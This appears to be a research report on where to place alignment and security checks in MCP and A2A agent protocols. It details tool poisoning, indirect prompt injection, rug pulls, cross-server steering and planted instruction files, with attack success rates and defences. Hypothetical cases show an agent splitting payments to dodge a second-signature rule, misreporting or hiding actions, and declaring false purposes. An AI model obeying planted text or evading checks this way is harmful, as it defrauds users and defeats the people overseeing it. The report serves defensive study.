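# Placing alignment checks inside agent communication and tool-calling protocols

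## How agents use protocols, and where a check can sit

Agent protocols are shared message formats that AI systems use to call outside software and hand work to one another. The best known are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to each other. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2026) dates Anthropic's release of MCP to November 2024 and Google's release of A2A to April 2025. Because much of what agents do now travels as messages in these formats, some companies and researchers want to check whether the user would accept an action, such as sending a payment or deleting a file, before the agent carries it out. They disagree about whether the check belongs in the protocol itself or in software along the message path. Others hold that neither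 can replace training the model to behave well.

### Agents, tools and MCP

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent runs the model in a loop. A surrounding program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, and the model writes a structured request to run one of them (a tool call). The program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then chooses its next step. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 18 agent protocols, describes the same cycle as perception, decision and action toward a set objective. Because the program acts on the model's requests, an error by the model can lead to a harmful action, such as sending money by mistake, as well as to incorrect text.

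OpenAI's function calling, released in June 2023, gave tool calls a fixed structure inside one company's products. According to Petrova and colleagues, MCP generalised the idea across vendors. MCP has been adopted quickly. The July 2026 release post from Model Context Protocol (2026) reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of the main developer kits, though downloads include automated installs and so overstate the number of developers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 950 tool-offering programs in the directory for its Claude assistant.

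MCP divides the work among three roles. The host is the application a person uses, such as a chat assistant or a code editor, and it runs the model or calls it over a network. The server is a program that offers tools, such as one for searching a mailbox or one for moving money. The client connects the two. The host creates a separate client for each server, and each client talks only to its own server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy and obtaining consent. The host keeps the full conversation, and each server receives only the context it needs.

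The client first sends a tools/list request, and the server returns its tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema that formally states the arguments the tool accepts. The host gives the model this material along with the user's request. The model picks a tool and fills in the arguments. The client sends that choice to the server in a tools/call request, and the server runs the tool and returns the result. The host adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats. If the server needs further input, such as a confirmation or a missing detail, it can reply with a request for it, and the client then repeats the original call with the answer attached.

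Under the specification of 28 July 2026, every request carries its own version, client identity and list of supported features, and the protocol keeps no session between requests. This replaced the opening handshake, still described in older guides, in which client and server agreed on a version. The change suits large deployments, since any copy of a server can answer any request, but it leaves more to developers. A researcher at the network company Akamai told SecurityWeek that critical security boundaries now depend entirely on how developers implement them. For instance, a gateway that needs to know whether a payment came after a suspicious email has to keep that record itself, because the protocol doesn't link the two requests.

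Tool descriptions and tool results both reach the model as text, so whoever writes them can try to steer it. They can plant instructions in a description (tool poisoning) or in content the agent reads, such as a web page or an email (indirect prompt injection). The Model Context Protocol specification, *Tools* (2026), recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and requires clients to treat a server's labels about its own tools as untrusted unless they trust the server. Because human approval is only recommended, an application can omit it and still conform.

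When Microsoft introduced a toolkit for governing tool calls in April 2026, it objected that MCP has no built-in policy check before a call runs. This fits the architecture document, which assigns that duty to the host but defines no message that carries a policy or a decision. The protocol does cover authorisation, and a server can hide whole tools from users who lack permission for them. But a user's permission to make payments doesn't establish that a particular payment is going to the right account.

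### Agents that delegate to other agents

A2A handles delegation. An agent publishes an agent card, a file that describes who it is, what it can do, how to reach it and how to log in. Another agent reads the card and sends a message. The receiving agent either answers directly or opens a task, a numbered piece of work that moves through stages (submitted, working, waiting for input, completed and so on) and usually produces an artifact such as a document. The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes "opaque execution" a guiding principle, meaning that agents cooperate without sharing their plans, memory or tools. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) treats this as the whole difference from MCP. The delegating agent gets a card, a task number and a series of states, but it can't see any MCP servers the remote agent may be calling.

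Version 1.0 of A2A, from March 2026, added signed cards, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). A signature establishes who issued a card, but not whether the agent behaves as the card describes. The foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, has hosted both protocols since August 2026.

### What an alignment check does

An alignment check tests whether a message or action fits what the user, the operator (the business that deploys the agent) or a stated policy allows. If it doesn't, the check blocks it, corrects it or escalates it to a person. A check on form alone does not qualify. For example, software can confirm that a payment request has an amount and an account number in the right format without testing whether the payment should happen. Yuan and colleagues found that most of the protocols they compared have increasingly mature support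 for delivering and structuring messages, but little for clarifying or verifying what the messages mean.

Google's Chrome browser has a second model, the User Alignment Critic, that examines the actions the browser's agent proposes. According to Google's December 2025 description, the critic vetoes an action that does not serve the user's stated goal and sends feedback so that the agent's planning model can form a new plan. After repeated failures, the planning model can return control to the user.

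The critic's name blurs the difference between security and alignment. Google presents the critic as a defence against outside threats, namely hijacking of the agent's goal and theft of data. Protecting a well-meaning agent from these is a security problem. Alignment in the narrower sense means restraining an agent whose own choices are bad, a problem that can arise with no attacker present. The US standards body NIST separated the two in a request for information in the Federal Register (2026). It listed attacks such as indirect prompt injection and poisoned training data, then models with deliberately placed backdoors, and then uncompromised models that pursue misaligned objectives or exploit loopholes in the task's specification.

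If the only threat is an outside attacker, a check can rely on the agent's own reports. For example, the designer can have the agent report which email an account number came from or flag text that reads like an instruction. An agent that is itself the problem may report falsely, so the check has to get its information some other way.

### An assistant pays the invoices

Suppose the owner of a small firm asks an assistant to pay this week's invoices. The assistant runs in a host with three MCP servers, for mail, files and payments. One email appears to come from a regular supplier and contains a planted request to replace the supplier's bank account on record with a thief's.

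The host collects the three tool lists and gives them to the model, which can now search mail, open files and make payments. The model calls the mail tool, and the server returns the week's invoices with the planted request among them. The server has worked correctly, since the owner asked for the invoices. MCP lets a server tag returned content with its intended audience, priority and last-modified time, but it has no standard tag for text that a stranger wrote. The model's input now contains both the owner's request and the thief's.

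This can lead to what NIST calls agent hijacking, in which an agent takes in data containing malicious instructions and carries out harmful actions as a result. The model may or may not check the supplier's record, which still lists the old account number. If it accepts the change, it calls the payment tool with the supplier's name, the invoiced amount and the thief's account number. The request passes every format check, the owner has authorised the assistant to make payments, and the firm does owe this supplier the money, so the account number is the only error. The payment server makes the transfer and returns a confirmation, and the assistant reports success.

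A confirmation window, if the host shows one, might have prevented this, but the owner would have had to notice that a row of digits differed from last month's.

The same set-up can go wrong without the thief. An agent trying to finish its task might split a large invoice into two payments to keep each below the amount at which the firm requires a second signature. A filter that searches incoming mail for planted instructions would not catch this, because the mail contains none.

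### Four places for the check

One place for a check is the protocol standard. The mail server's reply would carry a standard label marking its content as untrusted, and the payment tool would carry another marking it as able to send money out. Any client that understood the labels could then ask the owner before letting the untrusted content lead to a payment. GitHub and OpenAI have co-written a draft proposal for trust and sensitivity labels along these lines, one of five label proposals reviewed in a March 2026 post from Model Context Protocol (2026). The post describes labels as useful inputs to a client's decision, but leaves hard guarantees to network controls and to sandboxing, which confines a program to a restricted environment.

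Rule-based middleware would run between the model's tool call and the payment server, either inside the host or in a separate gateway. A policy engine, a program that applies written rules to proposed actions, could refuse any transfer to an account missing from the supplier file or hold it for the owner's approval. Microsoft favours this position because it wants the checks around sensitive resources to be deterministic, so that the same request always gets the same answer.

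The July 2026 version of MCP makes part of the middleware's job easier, since requests sent over the web now carry the tool's name in a header that a gateway can read without opening the message. The header would show that the assistant is making a payment, but the account number is in the body. A server can have chosen arguments copied into headers too, but MCP's guidelines discourage this for secrets and personal data, which may well include a bank account number. A gateway therefore has to read the whole request to apply a rule about accounts.

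A reviewing model could sit at the same point on the path as the policy engine and use judgement instead of written rules to compare the proposed payment with what the owner asked for. Google favours this position for Chrome, where the critic receives only metadata about the proposed action and no unfiltered web content, which might contain planted text. This isolation protects the critic from direct poisoning. In the invoice case, however, a payment to a known supplier for the right amount looks like what the owner wanted, and a reviewing model without access to the supplier file would have little reason to reject it.

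The last of the four places for a check is the model itself. Training would teach it to treat an email as information and never as an order, so that it would detect the changed account, compare it with the file and check with the owner. Researchers who doubt that outside checks can cover every bad action prefer to train good behaviour into the model, an approach called model-internal alignment. This is the only one of the four places where a check can act before a bad tool call exists.

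Delegation limits what any check outside the agent doing the work can inspect. If the assistant sent the invoices over A2A to a bookkeeping agent that another company runs, software on the owner's side could read the outgoing message and the finished report, but not the payment call unless the other company chose to expose it.

A firm can use several placements at once. Google Cloud describes the critic as one layer among several, alongside limits that confine the browser's agent to websites relevant to its task. So the argument is mostly about which placement should carry the weight, and four questions divide the sides:

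- Can software that reads only messages see enough to tell the thief's account from the supplier's?
- Which placement stops more attacks, and what does it cost in delay, money and legitimate payments refused?
- Does a check still work if the agent, rather than an email, is the source of the harm?
- Who writes the rule about new bank accounts, and which of the companies behind the host, the server and the model has to enforce it?

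## How tool poisoning and prompt injection work

In the invoice example, the thief's request works because the model receives the owner's instructions and the supplier's email as one stream of text. Markers in that stream label each part as a system instruction, a user's message, the model's own reasoning or the output of a tool. Developers train models to follow the user and to treat tool output only as information. But the markers are part of the same input, and nothing in the model's design forces it to treat each part according to its label.

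Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how far models respect these markers. They wrapped the same passages of web text in each of five markers and trained a simple classifier (a probe) to identify the marker from a model's internal activity. Because the wording was the same for every marker, the probe could learn only the marker's effect. The researchers then labelled messages written by real users as tool output. The way the text sounded outweighed its label in all four models they examined, with the probe still giving it a 76–88% chance of being a user's message.

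The same measure predicted which attacks would succeed. Ye and colleagues tried 1,000 times to get an agent to upload a secret file while it summarised a web page, changing only the framing around the planted command. The success rate rose from 2% when the command registered least as a user's message to 70% when it registered most. They conclude that models resist known attacks by memorising their patterns, not by recognising who wrote the text. The probes ran only on open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the finding about model internals may not carry over to the largest commercial systems. However, a related attack that imitates a model's own reasoning worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 family, producing harmful answers in 17–52% of attempts.

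The model could therefore misread the labels even if every message were labeled correctly, but software outside the model could act on them reliably.

### Planted results and poisoned descriptions

Indirect prompt injection usually arrives in a tool result, as the thief's email did. Tool poisoning takes effect earlier, because the model receives every tool description before the agent starts on the task. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) gave the attack its name. The company, which sells security tools for agents, built a server with a tool for adding two numbers and hid instructions in the tool's description. When a user of the code editor Cursor asked for a sum, the agent read the user's private login keys and passed them to the server as an extra argument. Cursor asked the user to approve the call first, as MCP recommends, but this didn't prevent the leak because the confirmation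 window showed a simplified view of the call in which the keys weren't visible.

A server can also change a description after the user has approved it, which Invariant Labs calls a rug pull. In a later demonstration, a server replaced the definition of a fact-of-the-day tool with one that made the agent send the user's WhatsApp history to a stranger's number. Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, considers rug pulls preventable, since the client can show the user the original description and alert them when it changes. Invariant Labs suggests that clients store a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, and compare it each time, though this doesn't catch a description that was malicious from the start.

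The model's input contains the descriptions from every server, so one server's description can alter how the model uses another server's tool. Invariant Labs also demonstrated this in Cursor, with a trusted server for sending email and a malicious one offering the adding tool. The adding tool's description contained a false rule about email. The agent then sent every message to the attacker, even when the user had named someone else, and it didn't have to call the adding tool. MCP gives each server a separate connection, but this doesn't prevent the attack, because the model still reads all the descriptions together. In the invoice example, the description from a fourth server that converts currencies could include a rule about the payment tool. Restricting what the new server may do would not help, because the trusted payment server makes the transfer.

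### Servers that don't know their caller, and agents that trust each other

Attackers can exploit another weakness without deceptive text. An MCP server often holds the password or access token for the service behind it, and that service receives only the server's identity. Many servers ask for authorisation once, store the result and accept later requests from any program that can reach them. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) call this caller identity confusion in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*. If the owner of the small firm authorises the payment server for the assistant, another agent on the same network may be able to make payments with that authorisation, without stealing a password.

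Huang and colleagues examined 6,137 servers by tracing the paths through their code from a tool call to a sensitive operation, and ran some of them to see whether a stored authorisation carried over. They found that 2,846 servers (46.4%) had missing, cached or reused authorisation. The share was 52% among servers for software developers. These figures overstate the number of servers open to attack, because a server that only one application can reach is at less risk. The team also found eight projects, among 87 popular MCP projects, with authentication faults that could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely. Some of the maintainers have since fixed them.

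When agents delegate tasks, they can pass on injected instructions as ordinary requests, which the receiving agent treats as coming from a trusted source. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*, describes attack chains of this kind demonstrated by Mohiuddin, a security researcher who calls the technique "protocol pivoting". The attacker enters through one protocol and uses the trust between agents to reach tools behind another, while each component does its normal job. Suppose the invoice assistant reads the thief's email and asks the outside bookkeeping agent, over A2A, to update the supplier's account. A signature would confirm the request, because it does come from the assistant, and the request need not mention the email.

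Injected text can also corrupt what a human reviewer reads. In April 2026, NVIDIA's red team showed that a compromised software library could write an instruction file for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Codex then added a five-minute delay to the program, under instructions to omit it from its summaries. According to a summary on daily.dev, comments planted in the code also steered a second agent, which summarised the change for reviewers. OpenAI concluded that the attack added no significant risk beyond that of any compromised library. That is fair for this attack, because such a library can already run its own code, but it doesn't apply to an attacker who can only send an email.

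### How often the attacks succeed

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, August 2025) was the first large test of tool poisoning. The researchers wrote 1,348 test cases for 45 live MCP servers with 353 real tools, each case pairing an ordinary user request with a poisoned tool description. They counted an attack as successful if the model requested a legitimate tool to carry out the malicious action. If the model called the poisoned tool itself, they counted the attack as a failure, because a user would be more likely to notice.

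The average attack success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5%, ranging from 5.1% for Alibaba's Qwen3-14b with reasoning turned off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that changed an argument in a call the user wanted, as the thief does with the account number, succeeded most often, at 46.7%. Models almost never refused, and the highest refusal rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, was under 3%. Most failed attacks failed because the model ignored the planted text. Turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate for Qwen3-8b from 14.0% to 41.8%. Wang and colleagues inferred that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they are better at following instructions.

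Results on 2026 models don't support that as a general rule. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran 45 attack scenarios in July 2026 on 18 models through 12 frameworks, the software libraries used to build agents. The attacks succeeded 22.9% of the time overall, but 0.4% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 49.7% against Amazon's Nova Pro. Three of Anthropic's newer models stayed below 2%, while its older Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were at 12.5% and 14.5%. For Mistral, the rate rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for its successor. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most plausible explanation is how much each company invests in alignment, though they could not observe that investment directly.

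The choice of framework made much less difference. Nine of the 12 frameworks had rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none of the 12 checked tool descriptions before passing them to the model. The clearest exceptions were accidental. Pydantic AI, for example, had a rate of 16.6% because it doesn't allow two tools to have the same name, which blocked 14 of the scenarios. So nearly all the resistance to tool poisoning currently comes from the model.

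The fall from 36.5% to 22.9% is not a reliable measure of progress, because the tests use different attacks and count success differently. DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 70.9% in MCPTox and 3.6% in the July 2026 test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a rate of 34.3% in MCPTox but 81–96% in three risk categories of *When the Manual Lies* (2026), a set of 32 poisoning cases run in a sandbox. Shaikh and Montaruli counted an attack as successful only if the agent dispatched the call. They did not measure how often each model finished its task without an attack, so a model that makes few tool calls could look safe. The secret verifiably reached the attacker's server in only 12.1% of their successful attacks, partly because many of the test's malicious tools were stubs that could not send anything. Comparing generations of one company's models within a single test is more informative.

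Even the lowest rates should be interpreted with caution. The July scenarios came from published techniques, so a model may have met similar attacks in training, and Ye and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of resistance breaks down against new ones. For example, in the AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* from the same month, researchers planted text in a third-party software library and had coding agents assess the library for vulnerabilities. The text hijacked Codex running GPT-5.5 and Claude Code running Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8, which had rates of 1.9% and 1.5% respectively in Shaikh and Montaruli's test. A single exploit doesn't establish a success rate, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one that works. Recognising an attack also doesn't guarantee that a model will resist it. In four of the ten cases where Sonnet 5 failed Shaikh and Montaruli's test, it explicitly identified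 the prompt injection but still made the harmful call.

Better models also help less when the attack doesn't depend on persuasion. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compared older and newer models on WebMCP, a related standard that lets web pages offer tools to agents. In the two conditions that relied only on a malicious tool being present, the newer models still called it 94% and 100% of the time on average. In the conditions that relied on the wording of a description, their averages ranged from 0% to 59%.

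Researchers have tested the other routes less. In *MCP Pitfall Lab*, Hao and Tan (2026) ran 2,579 trials on four models and found that instructions hidden in images succeeded 38.7% of the time, compared with 22.6% for poisoned descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli could test injection between agents on only one framework that supported delegation, where 16 of 120 attempts succeeded. These results show that the route works but are too limited to estimate how often it would succeed elsewhere.

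### The lethal trifecta

How much damage an injection does depends on what else the agent can access. Willison (2025), who coined the term prompt injection, argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can easily steal data from any agent that has access to private data, reads content an attacker could have written, and has some way to send information out. Even a request to load an image can send data out, since the image's address can contain the stolen text.

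Each of the three ingredients can come from a different tool, and each tool can be harmless alone. A user who approves a file reader one day and a web browser the next has approved the dangerous combination without reviewing it. The risk depends on everything that shares the model's input during a session, so reviewing one tool at a time will miss it. Willison criticizes MCP for encouraging people to mix tools from many sources. A single server can also provide all three ingredients. GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues, which anyone can file, access private code, and open a public pull request containing what it had read.

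Vendors have usually fixed such flaws in their own products by blocking the route through which data could leave, but they can't do this for a combination of tools that a user has put together. The host, or a gateway that keeps its own record of the session, could detect that all three ingredients are present.

The trifecta describes data theft, but other harms do not require all three conditions. The invoice fraud needs only an untrusted email and a tool that can make payments, so cutting off the assistant's access to private files would not have prevented it.

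### Cases outside the laboratory

Coding agents automatically read an instruction file, often named AGENTS.md, from the folder in which they start. In October 2026 the security company Forever Security reported an attack, described in its *Markdown Is the New Executable*, in which such a file planted in a customer's Downloads folder directed an agent to install a software package already known to be malicious. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, reports that the company stopped the agent before any code ran but could not determine how the file had got there. Forever Security says that a website can place a file in the folder without a click, and in its own tests similar files hijacked both Codex and Claude Code. The company sells monitoring for AI agents, and Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, points out that nobody has independently checked its figures.

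Instruction files make a good target because agents are meant to obey them. According to Vaughan (2026), researchers at Concordia University tested 696 variants of an attack that plants text in software issue reports in *IssueTrojanBench*. The attack succeeded 79% of the time when it targeted the agent's instruction file. An attacker who can alter that file also influences later sessions.

In the second case, a developer found in December 2026 that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool was returning errors with instructions for AI agents. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the text asked the agent for the computer's login name, its network address, the agent's current task and the instructions it was working under. Alibaba Cloud confirmed the practice, described it as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, and said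 it would stop returning such prompts. No evidence has emerged that any agent complied. The developer checked the connection and found a valid certificate for the company's own domain, so the source was genuine, but the text asked for data that the developer's queries did not need.

Neither case led to a known theft, and the reports describe no MCP server in either. The planted text came from a local file in one case and from a command's output in the other. A check built only into MCP messages would have missed both, unless the agent read files and ran commands through MCP servers.

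Attempts at indirect prompt injection seem to be increasing. The security company Check Point detected about five times as many in May 2026 as in March, reaching nearly 1% of the prompts it observed, according to figures cited in SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026). Detections can also rise because a detector improves or its customers change, and they don't show how many attacks worked. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for these attacks.

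### What a patch can fix

Some MCP security problems are ordinary programming errors. Willison gives the example of a server that inserts text from a request directly into an operating system command, a mistake programmers have long known how to avoid. Antipov describes a flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox that let an attacker redirect the server to internal network addresses. Google fixed it in version 1.5.0.

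A poisoned description involves no such error, because the server puts text in a field meant for text, the client delivers it intact, and the model reads it. When Shaikh and Montaruli reported the lack of checks to LangChain, the most widely downloaded of the frameworks they tested, its maintainers replied that the library is meant to pass on the information exactly as specified. Any implementation that follows the standard can have the same weakness, and so can an agent that calls tools without MCP. Patches tend to block one route of attack and leave others open. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic issued three patches in six months against instructions hidden in configuration files, and that AI Now's attack bypassed all three by using a README, the plain text file that introduces most software projects.

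Caller identity confusion and rug pulls fall between the two. Ordinary engineering can fix the first by tying each authorisation to a caller and the second by checking tool descriptions for changes, but every server or client developer has to implement the fix.

A well-built server can also limit the damage from an injection that has already succeeded. Hao and Tan tested servers before and after adding safeguards such as lists of permitted destinations. In one case, the agent copied an attacker's address from a planted image into a tool call. The original server accepted the address, but the hardened one rejected it. A payment server that accepted only accounts in the supplier file would block the thief's transfer in the same way, even though the model had acted on the email. This method works better for payments to regular suppliers than for email, because users often have good reason to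 write to someone new.

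## The case for writing checks into the protocol

A payment server that rejects unknown accounts protects only the firms that use it. Another payment server may lack the safeguard, and the owner of a small firm has no easy way to tell which server has it. People who want checks in the protocol start from this problem. A compulsory rule in the standard applies to every conforming product, so it doesn't depend on thousands of application developers each thinking of it, building it and maintaining it.

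Current practice gives the argument some support. Huang and colleagues found missing, cached or reused authorisation in nearly half the servers they examined, and none of the 12 frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli tested checked tool descriptions. Yuan and colleagues add that because protocols offer weak support for clarifying and verifying meaning, developers have to do this work in prompts, wrappers and application code. Each team then solves the problem in its own way, which makes products harder to maintain and to connect.

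The MCP specification requires clients to distrust labels from servers they don't trust, but it defines no check on whether the user would accept a given action. A June 2026 draft submitted to the IETF, which publishes internet standards, traces several classes of vulnerability to a lack of binding security requirements in MCP. That overstates the gap, since the rule on labels is binding.

A compulsory rule can also spread quickly, because developers can get it from the official developer kits. The TypeScript, Python, Go and C# kits all supported the July 2026 revision of Model Context Protocol on the day it was released. Under the new process described in the release-candidate post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a change to the standard can't become final until the conformance suite includes a test for it, and the maintainers grade the kits against the same suite. Such a test can confirm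 that software rejects a malformed message, but many proposed checks depend on the contents of a well-formed message being true, which the test can't confirm.

### What AttestMCP would add

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) argues that MCP's three main weaknesses are in its design, so hardening individual servers will not remove them. First, servers declare their own capabilities, and the client has no independent source to check the declaration against. Second, servers can ask the host's model to write text for them, a feature called sampling, and can mark the prompt as if the user had written it. Third, the specification sets no boundary between servers connected to the same host, so text from one can steer calls to another.

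Sampling shows why Maloyan and Namiot want a rule in the standard. Host developers could choose whether to show users which prompts came from a server, and none of the three hosts examined (Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue) did so. A compulsory label would remove that choice.

Maloyan and Namiot ran 847 attack scenarios to measure how much the protocol matters. They adapted 710 from two existing prompt injection tests, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and wrote 137 for features specific to MCP. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B and used five MCP servers. Four servers handled files, code repositories, databases and Slack messages, and the fifth was deliberately hostile. For comparison, the researchers gave agents equivalent tools through direct function calls, with the same planted text and matched network delays. Attacks succeeded 26.4% of the time with direct calls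 and 52.8% of the time through MCP.

Their proposed extension, AttestMCP, has four main parts:

- A capability certificate is a signed file that names a server, lists the features it may use and carries an expiry date. Platform companies such as Anthropic and JetBrains would issue certificates and recognise one another's. A commercial server would have to prove that it controls its web domain, and an open-source one would have to prove that it controls its account at a package registry.
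- Message authentication adds a code to each message, computed from the content and a secret key, so that the receiver can detect tampering. A timestamp and a one-time number prevent an attacker from resending an old message.
- Origin tags mark each sampling request with the server it came from.
- Consent for data flow means that data from one server can reach another only if the user agrees.

With the AttestMCP extension, a client could accept unsigned servers with a warning, ask the user about each one, or refuse them all. The extension added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to a message, or 2.4 once the client had stored the certificate, which is little compared with the half-second or more a model usually takes to respond. It reduced the overall attack success rate to 12.4%.

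| Attack | Direct calls | MCP | MCP with AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted in retrieved content | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool responses | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| One server steering calls to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Prompts sent through sampling | none possible | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| All scenarios | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

The risk also grew with the number of servers. Attacks from one hostile server succeeded 47.8% of the time when it was the only server connected and 78.3% of the time when it was one of five. This supports a rule in the protocol or the host, because a server's developer can't control what else the user has connected.

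### How far the numbers hold

*Breaking the Protocol* states in its abstract that MCP amplifies attack success by 23–41%. Its detailed results show increases of 16.6 to 41.6 percentage points, so the abstract omits the smallest increase and gives points as percentages. In the paper's separate comparison with published results on the original benchmarks, the increase is only 7–15 points.

It is also unclear what in MCP would cause the increase. Maloyan and Namiot attribute the large rise in cross-server attacks to the lack of a boundary between servers, but an agent that calls several tools directly also puts all their output into one model's input. The 16.6-point rise for instructions planted in retrieved content is harder to explain, since the model should receive much the same text with or without MCP. The study is stronger evidence that agents using MCP were easy to attack than that MCP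 was the cause.

The result for AttestMCP has a more serious inconsistency. Maloyan and Namiot say that the extension asks the user by default before data passes between servers, but the 8.7% success rate they report for cross-server attacks matches a strict ban on such data flow. In their own test of isolation settings, asking the user cut attack success from 61.3% to 31.7%, and agents completed 87.4% of their tasks, compared with 94.2% without isolation. The strict ban cut attack success to 8.7%, but agents completed only 61.8% of their tasks. Either they evaluated AttestMCP with the strict setting, in which case more than a third of tasks would fail, or the figure is wrong for the default. If the four attack types count equally, replacing 8.7% with 31.7% raises AttestMCP's average attack success rate from about 13% to 19%, which is still a large improvement on MCP alone.

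The same problem affects Maloyan and Namiot's comparison with a simpler defence, an instruction telling the model never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation. This instruction reduced cross-server attacks to 47.2%. They compare that figure with 8.7% and conclude that protocol-level isolation is necessary. The advantage is real but much smaller when the comparison uses 31.7%.

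Even the 31.7% assumes that users read every request carefully rather than clicking out of habit. Maloyan and Namiot did not test attacks designed to get around AttestMCP, and all three models date from 2024, so the absolute rates may be a poor guide to current models. They also report results only for AttestMCP as a whole, not for its separate parts. Consent probably accounts for much of the effect, since a valid signature doesn't change the contents of a retrieved document.

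Maloyan and Namiot ran AttestMCP as an add-on in the client, so the measured benefit didn't require a change to the standard. Adding it to the standard would increase coverage, but only if servers adopt it. Maloyan and Namiot warn that if most servers remain unsigned, users will leave their clients on the permissive setting and lose the protection.

In the invoice example, AttestMCP would probably not stop the thief. The mail and payment servers are genuine, so their certificates and messages would pass. The client would prompt the owner to allow data from the mail server to reach the payment server, and the owner would agree, because paying emailed invoices requires it. The prompt would help only if it also showed that the account number had changed.

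### What a signature can establish

Certificates address some problems. Maloyan and Namiot surveyed 127 guides to installing MCP servers and found that 73% told users to run code straight from a repository without verifying it. A user who follows such a guide could install a lookalike server, and a signature would help expose it. But a signature doesn't establish that the genuine publisher's code is safe.

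*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a signed tool that extracts text from documents. The tool did its job but also kept data from earlier calls and added it to later requests to a permitted service. MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that restricts which files a tool can open and which addresses it can reach, blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted address in every trial but never stopped the hidden leak. Across 91 variants of malicious tools, a list of permitted addresses stopped all 71 that sent data to an attacker's own machine and none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted address.

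Aun and colleagues' remedy is to control what data the code receives. Each call runs in fresh, disposable copies of the tool, and each copy gets only the data that its destination may see. They detected no leak in 153 attack runs, while the alternatives they tested leaked in 5.9–74.5% of runs. Calls that needed a single copy took 10–49 milliseconds. The method requires someone to label the data and decide which destinations may receive it, and it doesn't address prompt injection that involves no hidden code. The isolation also has to happen where the tool runs, so a message standard could carry the labels but not isolate the data.

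### Usage terms and shared meaning

AttestMCP is a security measure, and a fully certified agent could still act against the goals or values of the organisation that runs it. Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta (2025) conclude in *HADA* that MCP and A2A handle tool discovery and message exchange but leave conformance with values "untouched". They reached this view after building a prototype for a bank, in which agents represent the business manager, data scientist, auditor, ethics manager and customer around a loan-decision program.

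In their scenario, the manager asks for lower credit losses, and the data scientist meets the target by adding the applicant's ZIP code to the model. A customer later objects that this could discriminate against poorer neighbourhoods. The system passes the complaint to the ethics manager, who orders the ZIP code's removal. Every message could have been correctly formed and authorised, so a security check would have found nothing wrong.

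The prototype also missed the problem, which the scripted customer found after the bank had approved the loan. The evidence comes from scripted dialogues and one public dataset of 614 loan applications, and it illustrates a gap in the protocols without establishing that a protocol could fill it. HADA runs as a layer on top of MCP and A2A, and the HADA paper leaves open whether future work should extend the protocols or add separate frameworks.

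*Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes to fill part of the gap with terms of use that agents must accept. Login methods control who may call a tool, but they are poorly suited to conditions such as a ban on keeping the results after the session or on combining data about several customers. Kadaboina built a system that recorded which terms human users had accepted, and found that they typically spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen. An agent could instead check the relevant clause before every action.

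The agent that offers a service publishes a policy document, in which each clause permits, forbids or requires something. The calling agent replies with a consent record that states, for each clause, whether the agent understands it and whether the agent disputes it. The service can then block only the functions that a disputed clause governs. Before each action, the calling agent writes an adherence record that cites the relevant clause and gives a decision (permit, deny or escalate) with reasons. A new version of the policy triggers a new round of consent, and a change in the caller's model or tools can also trigger one.

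Kadaboina used a model checker, a program that explores every possible state of a system within set limits, to confirm nine properties of this process, including that no function runs without recorded consent. There is much less evidence from running agents, only a demonstration with one marketing agent and one data-analysis agent. The policy banned using the data for behavioural profiling. A call declaring that purpose was refused, while one declaring statistical analysis went through.

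The demonstration also shows the main weakness, because the system blocked the first call only after the caller had declared the forbidden purpose. An agent that declared a false purpose could have passed. In a stricter mode, the service makes the decision, but it still relies on what the caller reports. Kadaboina assumes that callers act in good faith, and argues that a false record would at least make it easier to establish who was at fault. Anumati could therefore help an owner audit an honest agent but would do little to restrain a dishonest one. A hijacked invoice assistant might even record in good faith that the thief's payment complied with every clause.

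Anumati defines new protocol records but leaves the core of MCP and A2A unchanged. Middleware at both ends enforces the terms. In the MCP version, the server announces the policy in its reply to the opening handshake, but the July 2026 revision of MCP removed that handshake. The announcement could move to the new discovery request, though clients don't have to send that request.

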